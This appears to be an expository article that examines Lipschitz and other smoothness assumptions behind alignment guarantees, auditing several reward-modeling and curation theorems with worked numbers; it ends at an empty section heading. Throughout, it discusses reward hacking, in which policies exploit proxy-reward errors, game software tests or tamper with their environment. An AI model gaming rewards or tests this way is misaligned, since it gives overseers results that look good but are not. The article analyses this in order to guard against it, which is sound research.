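# Smoothness assumptions in AI alignment guarantees

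## What smoothness means and why guarantees assume it

A smoothness assumption is a premise that a small change in a function's input produces only a small change in its output. Mathematicians often rely on such premises because without one, a measurement at a single point gives no information about nearby points. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, the function is usually a score, such as the quality of a response or the verdict of a judge. Many theorems about safe or aligned behavior hold only if that score is smooth, so anyone applying one to a real system has to check whether that system's scores are smooth.

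### Reward models and the policies trained on them

Language models get much of their behavior from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People find it hard to write down what makes a response good and much easier to pick the better of two. Developers therefore show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, record the choices, and fit a function r that gives every response a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

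P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Training searches for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every response's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single score. The new layer computes that score from a list of features, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta.

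The formula assumes a true reward, the score that would express what people actually want. Nobody observes this score, so training uses a proxy reward in its place, such as the reward model, hand-written rules, or AI judges (language models prompted to grade responses).

Next, developers train the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible response; here it is the language model itself. They push up its average proxy reward and subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

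maximize E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities π have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose all responses to a prompt deserve the same score, but the reward model overrates one of them by one point, and the reference policy produces that response once in 10,000 tries. With τ = 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and the optimized policy produces it roughly 69 percent of the time.

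This is a small example of reward hacking, in which optimization drives the policy toward responses whose proxy reward is high but whose true reward is not correspondingly high. The reward model in the example is almost perfect on average, but Liu and colleagues explain that good average accuracy on the collected comparisons does not prevent reward hacking, because the optimized policy may favor responses that were rare or absent in them. Typical results are repetitive or long-winded texts that score well but that people judge poorly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the phenomenon to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable once people optimize hard for it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats policy training as the move of an adversary trying to find the largest exploitable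 error in the current reward model.

The term also covers behavior that has little to do with learned scores. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes gaming software tests and tampering with the environment in which code runs. It cites a tool-use benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent and R1-Zero, a variant with added reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent. The survey treats this comparison as suggestive because it covers only one family of models. Smoothness matters most when the flaw is a scoring error at particular inputs.

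Theorists offer guarantees against this danger. A guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these premises hold, the loss is at most this". *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of how well one can reconstruct a function from samples, explains the logic. Before sampling, we know only general properties of the function, such as its smoothness. Those properties define a class of functions, any of which might be the real one, and the guarantee is the worst error over that class. If the real function lies outside the class, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to it.

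### Lipschitz, β-smooth and Hölder continuous

A function f is Lipschitz if some finite number L satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y,

where d is a distance, a rule for how far apart two inputs are (a delicate choice when the inputs are texts). The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in output and the distance between inputs. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the condition with two straight lines of slope L and −L, between which the function has to stay. The logistic function makes a convenient numerical example. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals 1/4, so L = 0.25. If the gap between two scores changes by 0.4, the predicted preference shifts by at most 0.1.

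A function is β-smooth if its gradient, the vector of its slopes, is itself Lipschitz with constant β:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x − y‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. This condition is stricter than everyday smoothness and, as Chewi (2026) warns in *Lectures on Optimization*, differs from the usual mathematical sense of "infinitely differentiable". It means that a straight-line forecast from x to y is off by at most (β/2)·‖x − y‖². For f(x) = x², the gradient is 2x, so β = 2. A forecast from x = 1 to 1.1 gives 1.2, while the true value is 1.21, so the error is 0.01, exactly the maximum allowed. Definitions vary slightly, and Chewi's requires only that the function not rise above the forecast by more than (β/2)·‖x − y‖², which is a weaker condition when the function is not convex (bowl-shaped).

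Neither β-smoothness nor Lipschitz continuity implies the other. The function x² is β-smooth, but it has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line because its slope grows without bound. The function |x| is Lipschitz with L = 1, but it isn't β-smooth for any finite β because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

Hölder continuity is a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. It requires |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · d(x, y)^α for some finite C and some exponent α below 1; setting α = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. The function √|x| qualifies with C = 1 and α = 1/2. A step of 0.0001 away from zero changes its output by 0.01, a hundred times the step, and a step of 0.000001 changes it by a thousand times the step. This ratio grows without limit as the steps shrink, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant L. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) uses functions of this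 shape as its example of a local Lipschitz constant that grows without limit near a single point. Guarantees based on a Hölder condition can be much weaker, since keeping the output within 0.01 allows the input to move by only 0.0001 when C = 1 and α = 1/2, compared with 0.01 for a Lipschitz function with L = 1.

The constants so far are global, meaning that a single number covers every pair of inputs. A local constant is specific to one point x and holds within some radius r of it. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it by the same inequality, with L replaced by a number that depends on x. The function x² on the interval from 0 to 100 has a global constant of 200, but around x = 1, with r = 0.5, a local constant of 2.5 is enough.

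For neural networks the difference is large. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as the worst-case sensitivity of a network's output to small changes in its input. The worst case over all inputs is hard to determine, but it can be bounded using the constants of the network's layers. Asadi and colleagues prove that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each therefore have a joint constant of at most 1,024, though the real one may be far lower. Local sensitivity is easier to measure. Researchers have tested reward models by altering an input slightly and observing how the score changes, but such a test covers only the neighborhoods of the inputs tried.

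### From one score to all its neighbors

The Lipschitz inequality, |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ L · d(x, y), lets us use one known score to bound the score of every nearby input. If a careful panel of readers gives a response 0.8, and L = 2, then every response within distance 0.1 deserves a score between 0.6 and 1.0, and the panel doesn't have to read those responses to establish this. A larger L shortens the distance over which the bound is informative. If scores run from −1 to 1 and L = 100, the inequality gives no information beyond a distance of 0.02, because no two scores can differ by more than 2.

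Several known scores constrain the function more than one does. Each sets a ceiling and a floor for the function elsewhere, and the true value lies between the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with scores of 0.2 at 0 and 0.6 at 1, and L = 1. Halfway between them, the ceilings are 0.7 and 1.1 and the floors are −0.3 and 0.1, so the score lies between 0.1 and 0.7. The best guess is the midpoint, 0.4, which is off by at most 0.3. Krieg and Ullrich show that, in one dimension with L = 1, this midpoint rule is optimal and its error never exceeds the distance to the nearest scored point. For a general L, the bound is L times that distance.

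No method can improve on this in the worst case. A function can equal zero at every scored point and rise between them as steeply as L allows. Krieg and Ullrich call this a fooling function. Its negative has the same values at the scored points, so any method that uses only those values must give the same estimate for both functions. For at least one of them, that estimate will be wrong by at least L times the distance to the nearest scored point.

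For a reward model, the known points are roughly the responses in its training comparisons. Their values are known less precisely than the analogy suggests, because annotators supply noisy choices between responses instead of exact scores. The analogy still explains why smoothness assumptions so often appear with assumptions about coverage, the degree to which the training data contains the kinds of responses that the optimized policy will produce. The error bound grows with distance from the data, and optimization moves the policy away from the data.

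### The covering argument

A scored point determines an L-Lipschitz function to within ε only for inputs within ε/L of that point, so knowing the function everywhere to within ε requires enough points for neighborhoods of that radius to cover the whole space. Suppose the space is the unit cube in k dimensions and distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Each neighborhood is then a small cube with sides of 2ε/L. About L/(2ε) of these fit along each edge, so covering the space takes about (L/(2ε))^k points.

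With L = 10 and ε = 0.5, that comes to 10^k points. A line needs ten, a square a hundred, and a ten-dimensional cube ten billion. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, and a space with that many dimensions needs 10^4096 points.

Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives a short proof that a smarter search would not need fewer points than the grid, even for the seemingly easier task of finding the function's lowest value to within ε. In the proof, an opponent answers "zero" to every query. If there are fewer queries than small cubes, at least one cube contains no query, and the opponent can place a dip of depth ε at its center without contradicting any earlier answer. Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, makes explicit in a version of the same proof that choosing each query based on previous answers does not help. Chewi notes that variants of the result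 also hold for algorithms that use gradients or random choices.

A flaw in a reward model can resemble the dip turned upside down, with a spurious peak in a region that no annotator has examined. A Lipschitz constant L limits the peak's height above its surroundings to L times its half-width, so it gives real protection against narrow errors only when L is small.

Estimating a function's average takes far fewer samples than estimating its value at every point. For a score between −1 and 1, the average of n random samples has a typical error of at most 1/√n in any dimension, so 10,000 samples give an error of about 0.01 or less. Krieg and Ullrich report that random sampling often gives no similar advantage when the estimate must be accurate at every point. A developer can therefore know a reward model's average error precisely and still know nothing about its error at the points the policy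 reaches.

A stricter kind of smoothness also doesn't stop the required number of samples from growing exponentially with the number of dimensions. Krieg and Ullrich cite a proof about functions with infinitely many derivatives, all bounded by 1. For an even number k of dimensions, any deterministic method needs at least 2^(k/2) samples to guarantee an error below 1 everywhere. It is more useful to know something about the function's structure, for example that it is a sum of pieces that each depend on a few variables.

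The calculation is a worst case, and real systems may need fewer points. Asadi and colleagues remark that high-dimensional data usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If so, the lower dimension would replace k, but even a dimension of 20 would require 10^20 points in the example. The ratio of L to ε matters at least as much as the dimension. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the base of the power is 1, and a single point at the center of the cube suffices in any number of dimensions. Raising L to 2 while keeping ε the same increases the count to 2^k, so a modest difference in one constant can determine whether a guarantee of this kind is strong or empty.

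### A premise in one line

The Lipschitz constant gets little attention given how much depends on it, and the smoothness assumption often enters a proof in a single line. For example, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward. One step of the argument assumes, in half a sentence, that the true reward is L-Lipschitz. The proof holds for any L, so it doesn't need a specific value. The paper acknowledges that the distance this assumption relies on "is difficult to define" for language models. Because the true reward is unobserved, nobody can measure its Lipschitz constant directly.

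The smoothness of a proxy reward can at least be measured, but benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged but makes the Lipschitz constant 100 times larger.

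Rare failures of the smoothness assumption matter more here than rare failures of a premise do in many branches of engineering, because selecting for high reward can make them common. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a spurious proxy reward higher than any legitimate one. A random check of 100 responses will find no such response about 99 percent of the time. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, will return one about 63 percent of the time at N = 10,000, and more often as N grows.

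## How to find the assumption in a theorem

A smoothness assumption is easy to miss because papers state it in different places and under different names. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies generative models that retrain on a mix of real data and one another's output, some of which people have filtered to keep the best. Its numbered assumptions concern the training loss and the training data. The condition that the reward is Lipschitz appears only in the wording of a proposition, and the argument for why it should hold is in a remark in the appendix. The paper also assumes "distribution sensitivity", which limits how far the distribution of training data can move when the models' parameters change. This is a Lipschitz condition, though the paper doesn't call it one. Phrases such as "bounded gradient" or "regularity condition" can signal a similar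 premise, so a search for "Lipschitz" will not find every case.

### Questions to ask

1. Which function has to be smooth? It may be the true reward, the proxy reward, the dynamics (how an environment responds to an action), the value function (the total future reward expected from a state), or the rule that combines several judgments into one verdict.
2. In which variable? A function can be smooth in a model's parameters and still jump when the text changes.
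3. Under which distance?
4. Over which region? A condition on all possible responses is much stronger than one on responses near the training data, but optimization may take the policy out of the smaller region.
5. How large is the constant compared with the function's range? If scores span a range R, the inequality gives no information beyond a distance of R/L.
6. Does the algorithm need to know the constant, or does only the bound mention it?
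7. Did the authors prove the smoothness or assume it?

The answer to the sixth question determines what goes wrong when the constant is larger than expected. Suppose an algorithm knows that one response scores 0.8 and approves every other response whose guaranteed minimum score is at least 0.5. If the developer enters L = 2, the algorithm approves every response within a distance of 0.15 from the first. If the real constant is 20, a response at that distance could have any score, and the algorithm will approve bad ones. Gradient regularization, the training method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, does not use L, which appears only in the supporting theorem. A larger L would not change how the method behaves, but it would weaken the theoretical reason for trusting it.

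### Proved and assumed smoothness

Some Lipschitz constants follow from algebra alone. The logistic function's constant is 1/4 whatever annotators want, so no theorem can fail because of that step. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) derives a less obvious constant for a training method meant to hold up when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Each update takes two responses to the same prompt and adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the change in the responses' relative log-probability, divided by a step size η, match the difference between their rewards. The loss is the squared difference between these two quantities.

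Two modeling choices make this loss Lipschitz in θ. First, the policy's log-probabilities are sums of features weighted by θ, apart from a normalizing term that cancels in the comparison. Each response's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and moving θ by one unit changes the mismatch by at most 2/η. Second, the parameters and rewards have fixed limits, which keep the size of the mismatch below some number K. Squaring the mismatch therefore multiplies its rate of change by at most 2K, so the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2K · 2/η = 4K/η.

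This constant helps show that an estimate from a finite sample is accurate for all values of θ at once. It doesn't limit how much the reward changes when the response changes. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and those features can jump between two nearly identical texts. The paper's assumptions about the world are that the reward is linear in known features, that the sampled responses vary in every feature direction, and that errors in the observed reward differences average out to zero. A reward model that always overrates the same response fits the last assumption badly, so proving that the loss is smooth doesn't settle whether the theorem covers reward hacking.

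Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, make a Lipschitz assumption about the response itself. Another step of their argument requires the proxy reward to be β-smooth. The Lipschitz assumption is a claim about what people want, so algebra cannot establish it. For any given L, one pair of nearby responses that deserve very different scores is enough to refute it.

A proved constant can still be too large to use. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a Lipschitz bound whose input is an entire reward function, as part of an argument for averaging several reward models. The distance between two reward functions is their root-mean-square difference over responses from the reference policy. If two policies are each optimized for one of these functions, their expected true rewards differ by at most

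C · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (distance between the reward functions).

The proof requires only that the rewards are bounded. In the worst case, the constant C is e^(2M/τ)/τ, where M is the largest absolute score and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With M = 1, C is about 7.4 when τ = 1 and about 5 billion when τ = 0.1. If the true reward runs from −1 to 1, the expected true rewards of two policies can differ by at most 2, so at τ = 0.1 the worst-case bound is informative only if the two reward functions differ by less than a billionth of a point. The actual constant may be much smaller, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that.

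### The defense that real data are finite

Zhang and colleagues argue that Lipschitz rewards are natural in modern machine learning because real datasets and benchmarks are finite, pixel values are bounded, and common training practices keep a network's parameters bounded. On a closed and bounded region, a network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, although a function such as √|x| may not. On a finite set of distinct inputs, every function has a finite Lipschitz constant, because one of the finitely many pairs must have the largest ratio of output change to input distance.

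All this is correct, but it shows only that L exists. It also applies more naturally to reward models than to the reward in the theorem, which stands for the preferences of the people who select the data, not for a network built from standard layers.

For text, the defense gives a constant that is worthless. Edit distance counts the tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, so two different texts are always at least 1 apart. If scores run from −1 to 1, no two scores differ by more than 2, and therefore

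|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ 2 ≤ 2 · d(x, y) for all different texts x and y.

Every reward function with this range is thus Lipschitz with L = 2, including one that assigns scores at random. This holds even if the set of texts is infinite. But L = 2 allows the scores of texts one token apart to differ by 2, the whole range of the reward, so knowing one score doesn't narrow down any other. An L of 0.1 would be informative, because it would constrain the scores of all texts fewer than 20 edits away, but the finiteness of the data gives no reason to expect an L that small.

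The Lipschitz constant L can also be large when inputs are continuous. If two images are 0.001 apart and should score 1 and −1, L is at least 2,000. Adding examples to a finite dataset can raise its constant but never lower it, so a constant computed on a benchmark may be too small for new outputs. A theorem about retraining requires a constant that holds for everything the models might generate.

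Premises other than smoothness can also be true but too weak to give a useful bound. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes language models that use their own log-probabilities as rewards. It assumes a positive margin γ, the smallest gap in log-probability between the model's most likely response and the runner-up, over all prompts and all rounds of training. The paper argues that γ is above zero because exact ties are negligible in practice. The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability of at most 1 − δ, and this bound is proportional to 1/γ. With 10,000 samples per round, δ = 0.5, and the most favorable values for everything else, the bound is roughly 0.02/γ, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A margin of 0.001 would give a bound of 20, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed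 1. Margins that small are plausible for long responses, where the runner-up may differ from the most likely response by a comma.

### Edit distance and distance in meaning

"This mushroom is safe" and "This mushroom is not safe" differ by one token. If the mushroom is poisonous, the first sentence should score near −1 and the second near 1, which forces L up to 2, where the assumption excludes nothing. Similarly, deleting one bracket can make a program that passed all its tests fail every one. Ackermann and colleagues describe rule-based rewards for mathematics that check whether the final answer matches the correct one, so a single wrong digit changes the reward.

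A good true reward must therefore change sharply over a small edit distance. A reward with L = 0.1 could separate the two mushroom sentences by at most 0.1, so forcing a proxy reward to be this smooth would make it less accurate about safety. Local constants don't help much, because the smallest neighborhood containing any other text has a radius of one token, which for many factual claims is enough to include the negation.

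Edit distance can also be large between two responses that should have the same score. A meaning-preserving edit, which changes wording or layout but should not change the quality of a response, may replace 40 tokens. The Lipschitz inequality still holds for the original and edited responses, but it allows their scores to differ by a large amount.

The usual alternative is a distance based on meaning. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the distance between two texts is the distance between their embeddings. If the network places the mushroom sentences far apart and paraphrases close together, a good true reward can have a modest L.

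If the reward changes gently with meaning, the embedding must then change sharply when someone inserts "not". By the product rule that Asadi, Misra and Littman prove for chained functions, the embedding's constant per token times the reward's constant in the embedding space must still be at least 2. Developers can test an embedding with pairs of responses whose correct scores they know. If it puts the mushroom sentences 0.05 apart, L is at least 40, and the inequality gives no information about responses more than 0.05 apart. If it maps both sentences to the same point, no finite L exists. Such tests can refute a proposed constant but can't confirm it, because optimizing the policy may turn up a pair that nobody tested.

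The choice of network to supply the distance is open. Ackermann and colleagues suggest the hidden space of the language model being trained, meaning its internal representation of a text. This representation is readily available, but it changes during training, so both the distance and L would change during the process that the theorem describes. Another candidate is a reward model's features. The proxy reward is usually a weighted sum of these features, which makes it Lipschitz by construction, with the length of the weight vector as its constant. The smoothness is again proved, but it gives no protection against errors in the features. If they place a harmful response next to a good one, the model will give both similar scores, and the mistake will look reasonable because the distance between the responses is small.

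### An audit of the curation theorem

The proposition by Zhang and colleagues concerns two models that are retrained in rounds. Each model trains on real examples, synthetic examples from either model, and synthetic examples that people have curated. A curator sees K candidates and picks one with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Under the proposition, the models converge to a single stable point if the share of real data is high enough. By a later theorem, the models' final alignment, measured as average reward, then differs from that of models trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data.

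| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which function? | The curators' reward and the two models; a separate assumption covers the gradient of the training loss |
| Which variable? | The inputs for the reward; the inputs and parameters for the models |
| Which distance? | Euclidean distance between images or, for language models, between logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens) |
| Which region? | A bounded set that has to contain everything the models generate |
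| What constant? | A single L for rewards and models, with no numerical value |
| Who needs to know it? | The training loop runs without it, but a developer needs it to choose the share of real data |
| Proved or assumed? | Assumed for the reward; proved for the formula that turns rewards into choices |

For language models, the choice of distance is a serious weakness. Curators read text, and a tiny change in the logits can change which tokens appear in it, for example by adding the word "not". The average reward over many samples changes smoothly with the logits, but curators choose between individual responses. One step of the proof also replaces the curator's pick with a weighted average of the candidates, which makes sense for pixel values but not for sentences.

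The unknown constant is also a problem for images. The proof combines L with K and with B, the largest possible length of a data vector, into C = LK(1 + LB/2). When both models update at the same time, the proof requires the synthetic share of each model's training data to stay below a threshold. This threshold is at most 1/(4(C + 1)), and only the best-behaved training losses reach that value. With K = 4 and B = 1, the permitted share is at most 3.6 percent for L = 1, 0.1 percent for L = 10 and 0.001 percent for L = 100. Once L is large, raising it tenfold cuts the share about a hundredfold. Setting B = 1 is generous, since even a small 32-by-32-pixel color image with values between −1 and 1 can have a length of 55.

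Besides smoothness, the training loss must meet another demanding assumption, strong convexity, which means that it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola in every direction. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are hard to verify for modern neural networks.

Its image experiment converged anyway, with synthetic data making up half of each model's training set. This proposition can't explain the result, because the formula caps that share at one quarter or less, whatever the value of L. In the experiment, one model's reward favored warm colors and the other's favored cool colors. Adding curated data raised the first model's reward when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the other model, and lowered it in a setting with a higher percentage. This is direct evidence that curation can backfire, and it doesn't depend on the smoothness assumption.

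## Reward models: treating sharp peaks as errors

A smoothness assumption can also help to find errors in a proxy reward. If the true reward changes only gradually, a proxy that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about the difference between them. Ackermann and colleagues use this inference to motivate gradient regularization. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, so they train the policy to avoid those peaks. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same argument about reward models for images.

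### The penalty

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters φ raises the average proxy reward J fastest. Its length, or norm, measures how steep that climb is. Gradient regularization maximizes

J(φ) − (λ/2) · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At an exact maximum the gradient is zero, whether the peak is sharp or flat. But close to a narrow peak the gradient is large, and training on random samples keeps the parameters moving around the top instead of letting them rest on it. The penalty therefore makes narrow peaks less attractive than broad ones.

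In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it, then computes the gradient again and measures how much it changed. In one math experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

### From a flat maximum to few sharp pairs

The theoretical argument has three steps:

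1. Penalizing the gradient norm favors flat maxima, where small changes to φ cost little reward. This is a familiar idea from supervised learning.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two close responses with very different proxy scores (Proposition 3.3).
3. If the true reward is L-Lipschitz, every such pair shows an error in the proxy (Proposition 3.4).

Proposition 3.3 extends a result by Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, who tested it on simulated walking robots. It treats a response as a point in a continuous space. The policy picks a mean response, which depends on φ, and adds Gaussian noise Z with a fixed covariance. The proxy is β-smooth in the response. Suppose the average proxy reward falls by at most m when the mean response moves by up to D. Then the slope of the proxy at the mean response is at most

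G = m/D + βD/2 + β · (average length of Z)

Call two responses a sharp pair if they lie within distance δ of each other and their proxy scores differ by more than K. If K/δ is larger than G, the probability P that two sampled responses form a sharp pair satisfies

P ≤ 2 · Pr(‖Z‖ > r), where r = (K/δ − G)/β

The slope can grow by at most β per unit of distance from the mean, so it stays below K/δ within radius r. A sharp pair therefore needs at least one response outside that radius.

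In one dimension, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, m = 0.05, D = 0.1, K = 2 and δ = 0.4, setting β = 10 gives G of about 1.8, r of about 0.32, and P of at most 0.3 percent. With β = 20, the limit on P rises to 68 percent. With β = 50, G exceeds K/δ and the proposition gives no bound. A bound is harder to get in high dimensions because the noise vector is longer. In 4,096 dimensions with the same noise in each coordinate, its average length is about 6.4, so even with β = 10, K/δ would have to exceed 64 for the proposition to give a bound.

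The argument depends mostly on the smoothness of the proxy. For a single prompt, the average proxy reward has zero slope at an exact maximum even if the peak is sharp, so the first two terms of G, the only ones that involve flatness, are unnecessary there. They matter when training stops short of the maximum or when the policy has to compromise between prompts. Assuming a small β is also odd for a method meant to handle proxies with sharp peaks. The proof connects D to flatness in the parameters only through an upper bound on D, but a guarantee would need a lower bound.

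### From a sharp pair to an error

Proposition 3.4 needs neither Gaussian noise nor continuous responses. It assumes a distance, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, an L-Lipschitz true reward, and K > Lδ. Its conclusion concerns the Bradley-Terry loss, the average of −log(probability that the proxy gave to the annotator's choice). The proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

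2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the true scores in a sharp pair differ by at most 0.5, so annotators prefer the better response at most 62.2 percent of the time. The proxy predicts at least 88.1 percent for the response it favors. The two probabilities differ by at least 0.258, so by a standard inequality the excess loss is at least 2 · 0.258² ≈ 0.133 per sharp pair. If 10 percent of pairs are sharp (P = 0.1), the excess loss over all pairs is at least 0.013. For comparison, a proxy that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69.

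The bound shrinks as Lδ approaches K. With K and P unchanged, it is 0.0045 at Lδ = 1, 0.0008 at Lδ = 1.5 and zero at Lδ = 2. From that point on, the true reward may change as steeply as the proxy does, so a sharp pair is no longer evidence of an error.

The inequality also shows only that many sharp pairs imply a large error. A proxy without any sharp pairs can still be badly wrong. Together, the two propositions therefore show that flatness limits one source of error, but they don't prove that a flat maximum has an accurate proxy.

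| Premise | Proposition | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous responses | 3.3 | No, text consists of discrete tokens |
| Gaussian policy with fixed covariance | 3.3 | No, the policy gives probabilities to tokens |
| Changing φ can move the mean response in every direction | 3.3 | Undefined, since texts have no mean |
| β-smooth proxy | 3.3 | Undefined without a continuous representation of text |
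| L-Lipschitz true reward | 3.4 | Depends on the distance, and nobody can observe the true reward |
| K > Lδ | 3.4 | Unknown, because L is unknown |
| Bradley-Terry preferences | 3.4 | An approximation |

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their Gaussian policy and language. A later method from the same Tokyo group does not need a distance between texts. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how small a change to the reward model's final weights would move a response from above the average score for its prompt to below it, or the reverse. Responses that a tiny change would move across the average then count less in training.

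### Experiments with reward models

Several of the experiments use TL;DR, a task in which the policy summarizes Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward, so the researchers can check the proxy on any response. This setup favors the theory, since a neural network may well be smoother than human preferences.

The evidence that gradient norm tracks proxy accuracy comes from a run with Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. As the gradient norm fell, so did the sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses. Sharpness here is the largest drop in average proxy reward over 32 random changes to the parameters.

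This correlation may have an explanation other than smoothness. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the gradient for a prompt is close to zero when its responses get similar scores. As a policy settles on similar responses, the gradient norm can fall along with the proxy's overconfidence, even if the proxy ranks responses no better than before. For two equally good responses, a proxy that gives one a 90 percent chance of winning has an expected loss of 1.20, while a proxy that scores them equally has a loss of 0.69. A second experiment, on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, is more persuasive because it varied the penalty directly. Stronger regularization lowered the loss, sometimes below its value at the start of training, which the researchers did not see with a KL penalty.

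Reference resets are an indirect way to reach flat regions. They keep the usual KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy about every 200 steps. The baseline is GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt, run with a fixed reference. Resets raised the win rate, the share of summaries that the large reward model scored above a human-written one, from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for Pythia 1B, from 68.5 to 76.4 percent for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate fell from 82.5 to 82.0 percent.

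In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/τ), so k rounds multiply them by exp(kr/τ), the same as a single round with penalty strength τ/k. In the experiment, the two approaches reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a much higher true reward, so the path that training takes must affect the true reward.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to a known tendency of stochastic gradient descent to reduce the gradient norm by itself. But their runs used Adam, a different optimizer that rescales each parameter's step. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) shows that with typical settings, including those used in these runs, Adam tends to hinder the reduction of the gradient norm for most of training. This result applies to training on the full dataset at each step and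 concerns a slightly different norm, so it doesn't refute the explanation, but the cause of the benefit from resets remains unsettled.

The explicit penalty did well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, provided both the training preferences and the final judgments. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and test accuracy for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, as percentages.

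| Task and source of reward | Qwen 2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rules | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rules | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
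| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The researchers repeated the AlpacaFarm experiment with the 1.5B model using three separately trained starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time but lost to reference resets once, in the run with the most accurate reward model.

The method did worse on TL;DR. In a test with Pythia 1B and a single random seed, its best win rate was 58.4 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for GRPO with a KL penalty and 78.1 percent for resets. That result came from a version that reuses the old responses for the second gradient to save compute. Strictly, the second gradient requires new responses from the shifted policy, but a version that generated them reached only 53.0 percent. The best-performing version therefore departs further from the theory.

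Baselines also need careful tuning. Ono and colleagues report a win rate of only 21.0 percent for a variant of GRPO with the same model, task and kind of judge as Ackermann's team used. They set the KL strength to 0.01, whereas Ackermann's team had searched values from 0.03 to 0.08. Other training details may differ, but the gap in win rates is large enough to suggest that a poorly tuned KL penalty is easy to beat.

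### Experiments in mathematics

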